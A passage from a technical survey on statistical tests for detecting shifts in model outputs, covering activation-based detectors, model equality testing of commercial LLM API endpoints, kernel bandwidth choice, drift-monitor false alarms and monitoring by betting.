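Johnston and colleagues also tested detectors that can use the unlabelled mixture of Alice's and Bob's test examples. Their quantum entropy score gives extra weight to directions in which the mixture varies more than the trusted examples do. Its average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, higher than that of any detector in the first table. For Mistral's sentiment questions it reached 0.975, compared with 0.658 for LOF on the same activations.

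Two other methods compare a Gaussian for the trusted examples with one for the test examples. On Mistral, a simple likelihood ratio averaged 0.828, and a mixture model that repeatedly reassigns the test examples to the two Gaussians averaged 0.778. Neither did better than LOF without test examples.

These methods need enough of Bob's examples to change the shape of the mixture. If only one output in 10,000 came from Bob, his outputs would add almost nothing to the variance in any direction unless they lay extremely far from the others.

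### Comparing a response with its own prompt

The ASK-NN test (Zakharov et al., July 2026) needs no reference sample from the evaluated regime because it compares the response's tokens with those of its own prompt. For each prompt token, the test counts how many of the k nearest neighbours are also prompt tokens. The statistic T is the sum of these counts, so it is high when the response has drifted away from the prompt.

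Let the prompt have n₁ tokens and the response n₂, with n = n₁ + n₂. Under the null hypothesis the positions of the points reveal nothing about which are prompt tokens, so every assignment of the labels is equally likely. There are nk links from a token to one of its neighbours, and each connects two prompt tokens with probability n₁(n₁ − 1)/(n(n − 1)). Multiplying gives the exact mean:

$$E[T] = \frac{k\,n_1(n_1-1)}{n-1}$$

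The variance, given the positions, is also exact:

$$\mathrm{Var}(T) = \frac{k\,n_1(n_1-1)\,n_2}{(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)}\left[(n_1-2)\,c + (n_2-1)\left(1+v-\frac{2k}{n-1}\right)\right]$$

Here c is large if a few tokens are neighbours of many others, and v is the share of links that run in both directions.

For a 300-token prompt, a 100-token response and k = 1, the expected count is 225 and the highest possible count is 300. If c = 1 and v = 0.5, the standard deviation is about 8, and a test at the 5% level rejects when the count exceeds about 238. Zakharov and colleagues prove that T is approximately normal for large samples and that, with enough data, the test detects any fixed difference between the distributions.

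On real hallucinations, its advantage over existing tests was small. The table gives the AUROC for ASK-NN, for an older symmetric test that also counts response tokens with response neighbours, and for a kernel two-sample test:

| Model | Task | ASK-NN | Symmetric | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Long answers (MS MARCO) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-7B | News summaries | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
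| Mistral-7B | Conversation (CoQA) | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Llama-2-7B | Long answers (MS MARCO) | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama-2-7B | News summaries | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama-2-7B | Conversation (CoQA) | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

ASK-NN and the symmetric test never differed by more than 0.03, and the reported uncertainties for ASK-NN ranged from 0.02 to 0.07. For news summaries by Llama-2-7B, none of the three methods was much better than guessing.

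The two nearest-neighbour tests differed far more on artificial data, with 250 reference points from a standard normal distribution and 250 points from a wider one. In many dimensions, points from the wider distribution are so far apart that their nearest neighbours are reference points, and the reference points' nearest neighbours are also reference points. The symmetric test adds a count that rises to one that falls, so its total hardly changes and it misses the shift. ASK-NN uses only the count that rises, and it had the highest power of all the tests compared.

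The same geometry suggests that a test rejecting only high values of T can miss a shift when the response's activations vary less than the prompt's. The prompt tokens can then have mostly response tokens as neighbours, which lowers T. The experiment included only wider distributions, so it couldn't reveal this.

The p-values are less reliable than their exact formulas make them seem, because the activations of neighbouring tokens depend on each other. The AUROCs in the table don't require valid p-values, but an operator who wanted a 5% false alarm rate would need them. Calibration was a problem even when Zakharov and colleagues compared human-written abstracts with abstracts by GPT-4, using one embedding per text. The normal approximation gave the wrong false alarm rate, and shuffling the labels of the texts brought it close to the intended level. Shuffling single tokens would ignore the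 dependence between them, so Zakharov and colleagues suggest resampling whole blocks of tokens as a possible alternative.

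## Comparing batches of text: which model is an API serving?

A customer who uses a language model through an API usually can't see its activations. Several companies may sell access to the same published model, and any of them can alter it, for example by lowering the precision of the weights (quantization) or by adding a watermark, a slight bias in word choice that makes the text recognisable later. A single answer rarely reveals such a change, because a model that picks its words at random answers differently each time, so the customer has to compare batches of answers.

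*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this question as a two-sample test. The customer sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several completions of each prompt from both. Because the prompts are the same, a change in the inputs can't explain a difference between the completions. The test doesn't need labels or the probabilities the model assigned to its words.

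### Average similarity within and between samples

The test starts from a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two outputs are. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between distributions P and Q is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = E\,k(x,x') + E\,k(y,y') - 2\,E\,k(x,y)$$

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ from Q. If P and Q are equal, all three averages are the same and the result is zero. (Gao and colleagues call this quantity the MMD. Most other papers use that name for its square root.)

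Suppose a prompt asks for the weather in three words. The trusted copy answers "warm and dry", "warm and sunny" and "cold and dry". The API answers "cold but dry", "cold but sunny" and "mild but dry". The kernel counts the positions where two answers have the same word. The three pairs within the trusted sample score 2, 2 and 1, an average of 1.67, and the pairs within the API sample have the same average. The nine pairs between the samples add up to 7, an average of 0.78. The estimate is therefore 1.67 + 1.67 − 2 × 0.78 = 1.78.

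A permutation test shows whether 1.78 is unusually large. The customer mixes the six answers, splits them at random into two groups of three and computes the statistic again. There are only ten ways to split them. The original split gives 1.78, the next highest value is 0.67, and the average over all ten is zero. Only one of the ten splits reaches 1.78, so the p-value is 0.1. With three answers on each side, it can't be lower, however different the answers are. With four on each side, there are 35 splits, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.029.

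If the API serves the same model, the answers are exchangeable and the original split is no more likely to stand out than any other. The false alarm rate therefore stays at the chosen level for any kernel. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, use a similar test on embeddings of model outputs. They explain that the test must shuffle the outputs, not the similarity scores, because scores that share an output are correlated. They also note that a p-value above 0.05 means only that the test found no difference in the chosen measure of similarity, not that the two distributions are equal.

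### The kernel's width as a bandwidth

For embeddings and other vectors, a common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2γ²)), where γ is its width. This choice makes the squared MMD a comparison of two kernel density estimates. Let p̂ be the KDE of the reference sample and q̂ the KDE of the deployment sample, both with normal bumps of bandwidth h. The integrated squared difference between them is

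$$\int (\hat p - \hat q)^2 = \int \hat p^{\,2} + \int \hat q^{\,2} - 2\int \hat p\,\hat q$$

Each integral on the right is the average overlap between pairs of bumps. The overlap of two bumps centred at x and y is proportional to exp(−‖x − y‖²/(4h²)), which is the Gaussian kernel with γ = √2 h. Up to a constant factor, the right-hand side is therefore the squared MMD, computed with each point also paired with itself.

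Unlike a KDE's bandwidth, the width doesn't have to shrink as the sample grows. Gaussian blurring of any width affects both densities equally, and the blurred densities are equal if and only if the original distributions are. The width therefore doesn't affect the false alarm rate, but it strongly affects the power.

### Three kernels for text

Gao and colleagues compare completions directly, without an embedding, and set the similarity of answers to different prompts to zero. They tested three main kernels:

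- The exact-match kernel is 1 if two completions are identical and 0 otherwise.
- The all-substrings kernel takes every possible sequence of tokens, multiplies the numbers of times it occurs in the two completions, and adds up the products.
- The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two completions have the same token, as in the weather example.

With the exact-match kernel, the squared MMD is the sum of (p(y) − q(y))² over all possible completions y. It is zero only if each completion has the same probability under both models, so with enough samples the test detects any difference. The all-substrings kernel can also detect any difference with enough samples, but it takes much longer to compute.

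The test can need an enormous number of samples. Suppose that for each of 25 prompts the trusted copy has a million equally likely completions, and the API has a million completely different ones. Ten completions per prompt from each side give 45 pairs per prompt on each side, so the expected number of exact matches is 25 × 2 × 45 / 1,000,000, or about 0.002. In nearly every audit no completion occurs twice, so all three averages are zero and the test detects no difference, even though the two models never give the same answer.

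The Hamming kernel gets information from almost every pair of texts, because even different texts often share a token at some position. In effect, it compares how often each token occurs at each position. It therefore misses differences in how tokens are combined, just as densities on single channels of an image network miss differences in how channels are combined. If one model answers "warm day" or "cold night" with equal probability and the other answers "warm night" or "cold day" with equal probability, each word is as common at each position in one model as in the other, and the squared MMD is exactly zero.

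The table shows the power of both kernels for Llama-3 8B with ten completions per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long, at a nominal false alarm rate of 5%. HumanEval is a set of coding tasks.

| Prompts | Change to the model | Hamming | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, five languages | Watermark | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Wikipedia, five languages | 4-bit weights | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| Wikipedia, five languages | 8-bit weights | 0.79 | 0.04 |
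| HumanEval | Watermark | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| HumanEval | 4-bit weights | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| HumanEval | 8-bit weights | 0.32 | 0.16 |

On the Wikipedia prompts, the exact-match test was no better than rejecting 5% of batches at random. It did better on code, probably because models repeat the same code more often than the same prose.

Gao and colleagues also tried a kernel based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Its power was only about 0.15 for all three changes to Llama-3 8B. The kernel was exp(−distance), which is below 10⁻¹² at 30 edits, so most pairs of long completions had almost no similarity. A bandwidth that is too small causes the same problem. A wider kernel might have done better, but they didn't test one.

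### What 250 completions detect

The main experiment covered five models from the Llama and Mistral families. Each prompt set contained the beginnings of 25 Wikipedia paragraphs, which the models continued for up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten completions per prompt, or 250 in each batch, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% across the kinds of change tested.

The median hides large differences between models. In an extended comparison of eight models, the power to detect 8-bit weights ranged from 0.06 for Gemma-2 9B to 1.00 for the two 70B Llama models. For Llama-3.1 8B it was 0.08, although the same test always detected 4-bit weights in that model.

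The test was much worse at detecting 16-bit weights (fp16) when the reference used 32-bit weights (fp32). Its power rose only slowly with more samples, while other two-sample tests reached full power with enough samples. Gao and colleagues conclude that the Hamming kernel doesn't capture the differences between the two precisions well. These differences may matter in practice, since the fp32 copy of Llama-3.1 8B solved 67% of the coding tasks and the fp16 copy solved 39%, though both copies of Llama-3 8B solved 17%.

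Other changes were easier to detect. The test had a power of at least 0.97 when the sampling temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, was 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1. The power exceeded 0.5 after only 42 steps of further training on Wikipedia text or on code. The effect of training on code was detectable even in continuations of Wikipedia paragraphs.

An API often returns text instead of tokens, so the customer has to compare characters. A completion of 50 tokens becomes up to about 1,000 characters, and the test's power drops. For Llama-3 8B, power fell to 0.62 for the watermark, 0.38 for 4-bit weights and 0.30 for 8-bit weights. With 50 completions per prompt instead of ten, it rose to at least 0.96 for all three.

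### Eleven of 31 commercial endpoints

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine providers that offered four Llama models. They accepted both the fp32 and fp16 versions as faithful copies, so an endpoint failed a test only if its output differed significantly from both. To reduce the effect of chance, they repeated each test on ten samples and flagged the endpoint if it failed at least half of them. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

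They flagged 11 endpoints: all four from Amazon Bedrock, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. The squared MMD between Perplexity's Llama-3 8B and the reference was 0.03, about the same as between Llama-3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, which had no flagged endpoints. The paper discloses this and states that no provider learned of the results before publication.

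A flagged endpoint differs from the reference but isn't necessarily worse. Among the flagged versions of Llama-3.1 8B, Fireworks' solved 68% of the coding tasks, about the same as the fp32 reference, while Groq's solved 26% and Perplexity's 6%. Across pairs of versions, the squared MMD explained about 39% of the variation in how far apart their accuracies were, but it doesn't indicate which of the two versions is better.

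Under the audit's strict rule, the power to detect 8-bit weights was 0.00 for Llama-3 8B and 0.12 for Llama-3.1 8B, so a provider serving an 8-bit version of either model would probably have passed.

### Ranks, random seeds and tool choices

Later methods gain statistical power by using more access to the model, or avoid some alarms by measuring less of its output. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a rank-based test that Zhu and colleagues proposed the same year. For each prompt, the test takes one completion from the API and typically 100 from a local copy of the model. It scores each completion by how highly the local copy ranks its tokens, then finds where the API's score falls among the local scores. If both run the same model, every position is equally likely, as with a conformal p-value. The customer needs the local copy's token probabilities but not the API's.

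DiFR removes most of the randomness that makes batches necessary. A language model can choose a token by adding random noise to every token's score and taking the highest total. If the provider and the customer use the same random seed, they add the same noise. The customer then feeds the provider's text into a trusted copy and computes, for each token,

$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

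where ℓ is the trusted copy's score, g the noise and T the temperature. The provider returned the token t*, and t̂ is the token that the trusted copy would have chosen. If they agree, δ is zero. If the totals are 5.2 and 5.1, rounding could explain the disagreement, but a gap of 3 suggests a different model or setting.

Tokens can't be expected to match every time, because processors can add numbers in a different order and round them differently, but over 98% matched in the tests. By averaging δ, Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit weights with an AUROC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, while the Hamming test used up to 12,500 tokens from each side. DiFR needs a known seed unless the customer sets the temperature to zero so that the model adds no noise. It can check a specific model, but it doesn't estimate the distribution of outputs.

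In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply the MMD to a model's choice of tools. They record 50 choices in each of 20 situations where the model can choose between several tools that do the same job, such as different calendar programs. Each situation has only about four to six possible outcomes, so identical choices are common and the exact-match kernel works well. The test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models and never found a difference when comparing a model with itself.

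Wang and colleagues also added a hidden system prompt to five models without changing their weights, using a single space, a short sentence or a longer customer-service prompt. The Hamming test rejected 10 of the 15 combinations, the rank-based test 8 and the tool-choice test 1. Wang and colleagues count these rejections as false alarms because the weights were the same. But a new system prompt can change the distribution of the text, as in the incidents with Grok, so many of the alarms would be correct for a customer who wants to know whether old test results still apply. The tool-choice test is better for identifying the model but worse at detecting a change in its answers.

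### Dimension and the median rule

High dimension harms the squared MMD less than it harms a KDE, because the squared MMD doesn't require a good density estimate at every point. But *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) shows that the squared MMD can shrink as dimension grows, which makes it harder to distinguish from zero. This problem is easy to overlook because the error in estimating the squared MMD has a bound that doesn't depend on dimension.

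To measure this effect, one has to decide how the difference between the distributions changes when coordinates are added. Suppose two Gaussians differ by one standard deviation in their first coordinate. If every new coordinate also differs by one standard deviation, the problem gets easier, and an earlier experiment of this kind found that dimension hardly mattered. Reddi and colleagues propose fair alternatives, in which the Kullback–Leibler divergence stays constant. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two densities. In the example, only the first coordinate may differ. For Gaussians whose means are a distance δ apart and whose coordinates all have standard deviation σ, the squared MMD is then about

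$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 \approx \frac{\delta^2}{\gamma^2\,(1 + 2\sigma^2/\gamma^2)^{d/2+1}}$$

With a fixed width γ, the denominator grows exponentially with the number of dimensions d. The median rule avoids this by setting γ to the median distance between all pairs of points. If γ were much smaller, nearly all pairs would have a similarity close to 0, and if it were much larger, nearly all would be close to 1. For standard normal data, the median distance is about √(2d). The table shows the effect of moving one coordinate by one standard deviation:

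| Dimensions | Squared MMD, γ = 1 | Squared MMD, median rule | Relative sample size needed with the median rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0013 | 0.028 | 1 |
| 100 | 4 × 10⁻²⁵ | 0.0030 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻²³⁹ | 0.00030 | 10 |

With the median rule, the squared MMD falls as 1/d, but the noise also falls, as 1/√d, so the required sample size grows only as √d. This increase is modest compared with the sample sizes that a KDE needs.

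The median rule isn't always the best choice. In simulations with Gaussians, it gave the highest power of all the widths tested. But with Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails, and a Laplace kernel, much larger widths did better. Like the rule-of-thumb bandwidth for a KDE, the median can be too wide when outputs form groups, such as code and prose.

### Very wide kernels compare only means

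When γ is much larger than the distances between points, the Gaussian kernel is approximately 1 − ‖x − y‖²/(2γ²). Substituting this into the squared MMD leaves only ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖²/γ², the squared distance between the two means divided by γ². Differences in variance appear only in the next term, which shrinks as 1/γ⁴. *Finite-Probe Total-Variation Certificates for Finite-Basis Drifting Models* (Andersson and Molén, 2026) proves a similar result for drifting models, which are generators that learn by moving their outputs along a kernel-based field towards the target data. With a very wide kernel, the field compares only means.

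Take a single score with a standard normal distribution and 100 observations on each side. The table gives the squared MMD divided by its standard deviation when nothing has changed:

| Kernel width | Mean moves from 0 to 1 | Standard deviation doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 10 | 35 | 2 |

The wider kernel is better at detecting a change in the mean and much worse at detecting a change in the spread. In many dimensions, the median rule already makes the kernel wide relative to the spread of each coordinate. With 1,000 standard normal coordinates, γ is about 45, while each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1.

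Chakraborty and Zhang (2019), in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, find a similar limit for the energy distance, a relative of the MMD based on ordinary distances between points. In high dimensions it detects only differences in the means and in the total variance. If the variance of one embedding coordinate rose and another's fell by the same amount, the energy distance would miss the change. They propose a different distance between points that makes it possible to detect differences in the distributions of single coordinates or small groups of them.

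The analyst can also combine several widths by computing the statistic for each one, dividing it by its standard deviation across the shuffled samples and keeping the largest value. Repeating these steps for every shuffle gives a threshold that keeps the false alarm rate at 5%. With widths of 1 and 10, the combined test would detect both changes in the table. Its threshold is somewhat higher than for a single width, because the largest of several values is more often high by chance. The combined test therefore has slightly less power than a test that uses only the right width.

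### When only 1% of outputs change

So far the provider has replaced the model for every request. Suppose instead that a fraction e of outputs comes from a new distribution R and the rest still come from P. The deployed distribution is then Q = (1 − e)P + eR, so

$$Q - P = e\,(R - P) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = e^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,R)$$

If a fraction e of outputs changes, the squared MMD is e² times its value for a complete change, so it is 10,000 times smaller when 1% of outputs change. The noise shrinks only as 1/N, where N is the number of outputs from each side, because the statistic is a squared difference between averages and each average has an error of about 1/√N. The customer therefore needs 1/e² times as many outputs to detect a partial change. If a test needs 250 outputs for a complete change, it needs about 25,000 when 10% of outputs change, 2.5 million when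 1% change, and 25 billion when one in 10,000 changes.

The square law fits well with experiments by Wang and colleagues, who simulated a provider that sells GPT-4o but answers some requests with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. In the table, the square-law predictions for the other percentages are based on the measured values at 0% and 100%.

| Share answered by GPT-4o-mini | Measured statistic (× 10⁻⁵) | Square law (× 10⁻⁵) | Test rejects |
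|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.7 | 6.7 | yes |
| 80% | 4.5 | 4.6 | yes |
| 60% | 2.9 | 2.9 | yes |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.2 | no |
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.3 | no |
| 0% | 0.75 | 0.75 | no |

The statistic isn't zero at 0% substitution because this version includes sampling noise. The test missed the substitution even when GPT-5.4-mini replaced GPT-5.4 for 60% of requests. Wang and colleagues argue that a provider gains little if it has to serve the genuine model for a large share of requests. But a provider that can use the cheaper model for half of them without being detected saves half of the cost difference.

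Combining several kernel widths doesn't change the square law, since the factor e² applies at every width. It can only reduce the starting figure of 250 outputs. A batch of 2.5 million outputs would contain 25,000 changed ones, far more than anyone would need to read to recognise the problem. If all the changed outputs contain a phrase that never occurs in the reference sample, a search through 300 outputs has a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the customer would have to know which phrase to look for, or have people grade the outputs and count the failures. Collecting millions of outputs also takes time, and repeating the test each day as they arrive produces more false alarms unless the threshold allows for it.

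## Monitoring every day: false alarms and harmless shifts

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm on one in 20 unshifted batches. A company that runs it daily for 30 days should expect 1.5 false alarms. If the days are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. If the company tests 14 independent quantities each day, it should expect 21 false alarms a month and at least one on about 15 of the 30 days.

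The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests. If each of the 14 daily tests uses a level of 0.05/14, or 0.36%, the probability of a false alarm on any one day is at most 5%. That still allows an average of up to 1.5 false alarms a month. To keep the whole month at 5%, the company has to divide 0.05 by 420, which leaves 0.012% per test. The correction works even if the tests depend on each other, but it reduces power, and the company has to know in advance how many tests it will run.

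### Five detectors on census data

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring with US census records of about 30,000 people, each described by 14 features such as age and education. In the first experiment, every daily batch was a random sample of 50 to 500 people from these records, so every alarm was false. In the second, ages rose gradually over ten days, by 5, 10, 15 or 20 years in total. Singh ran each configuration with five random seeds.

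One of the detectors was the population stability index (PSI), a histogram measure that lenders use to check whether new applicants resemble earlier ones:

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_{b} (q_b - p_b)\,\ln\frac{q_b}{p_b}$$

p_b is the share of the reference sample in bin b, and q_b is the share of the new batch in the same bin. Singh used ten bins, each holding a tenth of the reference sample, and the usual alarm threshold of 0.2.

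This threshold is the same for every batch size. In a batch of 50 people, each of the ten bins should hold about five. Suppose four bins hold 1, 9, 3 and 7 people and the other six hold five each. Chance alone produces counts at least this uneven about half the time, yet the PSI is 0.21. When there is no shift, the PSI averages about 9/n for a batch of n people, which is 0.18 for 50 people and 0.045 for 200.

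The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test adjusts its threshold for the batch size, n. At the 5% level and with a much larger reference sample, it detects a shift when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeds about 1.36/√n, which is 0.19 for 50 people and 0.096 for 200. The KS test is weak in the tails, since a change in 1% of outputs can't create a gap larger than 0.01. For shifts in rare events, Dolin and colleagues recommend the Anderson–Darling test, which gives the tails more weight.

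Singh also tested the MMD, the kernel distance used to compare batches of text, and the least-squares density difference (LSDD), which estimates the difference between two densities directly instead of estimating each one. The fifth detector, adversarial validation, trains a classifier to distinguish the batch from the reference sample and raises an alarm if the classifier's AUROC is at least 0.6.

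| Detector | False alarm days in 30, batches of 50 | False alarm days in 30, batches of 200 | Drift days detected, 5 years | Drift days detected, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |

PSI still raised false alarms on 29 of 30 days with batches of 100, more than expected from the average of 9/n. This may be due to features such as country of birth, where nearly everyone in the data has the same value. The bins for these features can't be equal, and rare values missing from a small batch push the PSI up. With batches of 250 or more, PSI raised at most 0.4 false alarms a month.

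The KS test's 90% depends on how fast the ages changed. If ages rose by the same amount each day, the results for all four drifts are consistent with the test raising an alarm once ages have risen by about four years. The 20-year drift reaches that point on day 2 and the 5-year drift on day 8.

### How a joint distance can miss a 20-year shift

The MMD missed even the 20-year shift, probably because the features have very different scales. Singh describes the preprocessing but doesn't mention scaling. One feature is a census weight that ranges from about 12,000 to 1.5 million. If two people's census weights differ by 100,000, an additional age difference of 20 years increases the distance between them only from 100,000 to 100,000.002, so age has almost no effect on a kernel wide enough for the weights.

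Scaling every feature to a standard deviation of 1 would fix this, though the 13 unchanged features would still dilute the change in age. The squared distance between two random people would average 2 per feature, or 28 in total. A 20-year shift is about 1.5 standard deviations, so it would raise the average squared distance between the samples by about 8%, to about 30. If age were the only feature, the average would more than double, from 2 to over 4. Dilution can hide a small shift, but it probably wouldn't hide this one, because for Gaussian data of this kind the squared MMD would be dozens of times larger than the noise in a batch of 200.

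### What the simulation leaves open

The study is small, with one author and one dataset. Its batches come from the reference data, so they lack the ordinary variation of real traffic, such as the difference between weekdays and weekends. A company should expect more false alarms than the table shows.

A more serious problem is that Singh says the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the published tables show identical figures with and without it for all three tests and all ten batch sizes. The paper also gives the corrected significance level as 0.007, although 0.05/14 is 0.0036. The MMD and LSDD tests needed no correction across features, because each gives one p-value for all 14 features together.

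An uncorrected daily test at the 5% level should raise about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days. Averaged over all batch sizes, the KS test raised 0.22, LSDD 0.34 and the MMD 0.18. A test at the 0.7% level would raise 0.21, so both sets of figures may come from the stricter threshold. In that case, the study doesn't show how often the uncorrected tests raise false alarms or how much the correction reduces power. Its clearest result is that a fixed PSI threshold fails on small batches.

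### Tests that allow for continuous watching

A company that monitors a model indefinitely can't divide 5% by the number of tests. Testing by betting avoids this problem. The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets on each new output that something has shifted. If nothing has shifted, the bets are fair, so the wealth is unlikely ever to become large.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, build on conformal test martingales, which bet on conformal p-values. As before, an output gets a small p-value if its estimated density ranks low. The monitor multiplies its wealth by

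$$h(p) = 1 + \epsilon\,(p - 0.5)$$

where ε = −1 is a bet on small p-values and ε = 0 means no bet. Suppose ε is −1 and the first output has a p-value of 0.02. The factor is 1 + 0.48 = 1.48, so the wealth rises from 1 to 1.48. If the next output has a p-value of 0.70, the factor is 0.80 and the wealth falls to 1.18.

Without a shift, the p-values are uniform between 0 and 1, and the factor averages 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches c is then at most 1/c. If the company raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often the company checks.

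The p-values also have to be independent, so monitors usually rank each output among all earlier ones, including those from deployment, instead of using a fixed held-out set. After a shift, though, the comparison group gradually fills with shifted outputs, so new ones start to look ordinary.

The guarantee delays detection. If every output had a p-value near 0, a single test at the 5% level could reject after the first output, but the wealth would take eight outputs to pass 20. The delay is longer if the shift starts later. With ε = −1 and no shift, the wealth typically shrinks by about 4% per output, and its average stays at 1 only because a few lucky runs offset many losing ones. After 100 unshifted outputs it would be about 0.01, and the same extreme shift would take 19 outputs to detect. Prinster and colleagues limit these losses by spreading the wealth over several values of ε, including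 0.

Partial shifts take much longer to detect. If 1% of outputs change and all of them have p-values near 0, the wealth typically takes 20,000 outputs to reach 20, even with the best fixed ε, about −0.06. If one output in 10,000 changes, it takes 200 million, so the square law applies here too. A bet that p-values below 0.01 will become twice as common would detect the 1% change after about 800 outputs, but the company would have to guess in advance that the shift will appear among those p-values.

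### Learning what to bet on

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the monitor choose its bets as data arrive. At each step it trains a classifier to separate earlier outputs from recent ones. The classifier's score for the next output, minus its average score on the reference sample, gives the return r, and the wealth M changes by

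$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda r_t)$$

where λ is the size of the bet. If the new output scores 0.8, the reference average is 0.5 and λ is 0.5, the factor is 1.15. The added 1 provides fresh money at every step, so earlier losses no longer delay an alarm much.

In exchange, the guarantee is weaker. If the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α, it runs for at least 1/α steps on average before a false alarm, but false alarms will eventually occur. A monitor that takes one step a day needs a threshold of 365 to average at most one false alarm a year. The proof holds only in the limit of a large reference sample, and the classifier must not be trained on that sample. In the experiments, 30 reference items were enough to keep false alarms under control.

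Zhou and colleagues tested the method on restaurant reviews, bird photographs and clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe. The share of reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The fastest monitor used a language model to propose yes/no questions about the texts, and it soon found the right question. A fixed monitor was slow, even though its designers knew what would change and derived its direction from sample texts about ambiance.

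The clinical notes came from a rheumatology department and covered the 60 days before and after a known update to the scribe. A monitor based on embeddings detected the update faster than the one based on questions, probably because the update changed the whole structure of the notes. All the adaptive monitors were much faster than the fixed ones.

The questions also helped explain the change. After the update, doctors restructured the drafts and deleted unnecessary text less often, and many rheumatologists reported that the notes had improved. The alarm had correctly detected a shift, but the shift was an improvement.

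### Detecting deterioration without labels

With enough data, a test can detect changes too small to matter. If the reference sample and the daily batch each hold 100,000 outputs, a KS test at the 5% level rejects when the largest gap between their cumulative distributions exceeds 0.6 percentage points. A company therefore also needs to check whether the model has become worse.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, address this question by measuring disagreement. Their method, D3M, trains a classifier whose last layer has a probability distribution over its outputs instead of fixed values. It draws 5,000 alternative sets of predictions for a batch and finds the set that disagrees most with the classifier's own. The alternatives should diverge only where the training data don't determine the answer. D3M repeats the calculation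 on 1,000 batches from the evaluated regime and raises an alarm if the new batch's disagreement is higher than that of, say, 90% of them.

The researchers compared D3M with several shift detectors, including one that fits separate KDEs to the reference sample, the new batch and the mixture of both. They used three datasets on which classifiers were known to get worse: heart patients from other hospitals, CIFAR-10.1 (new photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10), and tissue slides from another hospital. The table gives the share of batches of 50 that each method flagged at a nominal false alarm rate of 10%.

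| Method | Heart patients | CIFAR-10.1 | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDE comparison | 37% | 4% | 23% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Detectron (earlier disagreement method) | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

On CIFAR-10.1, the KDE and the MMD flagged a smaller share of batches than the nominal false alarm rate. Detectron did better than D3M on two datasets, but it needs the training data and must retrain models during monitoring. With batches of 200, D3M flagged at least 99% of them on every dataset.

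These figures favour D3M because the researchers chose its settings partly by how well it detected those shifts, and counted only training runs in which the false alarm rate stayed below 10%. On the heart patients, its detection rate still had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs.

The more informative test used hospital records of over 200,000 patients and a model that predicts death within 14 days. The researchers trained the model on data from before 2018 and monitored it in half-year periods until 2021. Its performance hardly dropped, so an alarm would have been unnecessary. D3M raised few alarms, and the other methods raised more. When the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients over 85 to the test batches, performance fell and all the methods detected the drop.

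D3M can't reliably detect some shifts, even with more data. If the alternative predictions disagree with the classifier on familiar inputs as much as on the new ones, D3M's chance of detecting the shift is no higher than about its false alarm rate.

### Shifted prompts and lost comparisons

For language models, *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) measured both the shift and the performance. Seegmiller and Preum divided 479,000 English prompts sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024 by time, user group and location. They grouped users by when they first appeared in the data and how many prompts they sent per day.

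They used these to build 192 settings, each with training prompts from one part of the data and test prompts from another. They trained three small models on each of 27 training sets, 81 in all. They compared each model with an "oracle", the same base model trained on prompts from the same part of the data as the test prompts. For each setting, GPT-4o judged which of the two answered each of 100 test prompts better.

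They measured the shift with MAUVE, which sorts embedded prompts into clusters and compares how two samples are distributed across them, much like a histogram in embedding space. A score of 1 means the samples match, and a score near 0 means they hardly overlap.

| Training and test prompts differ in | MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
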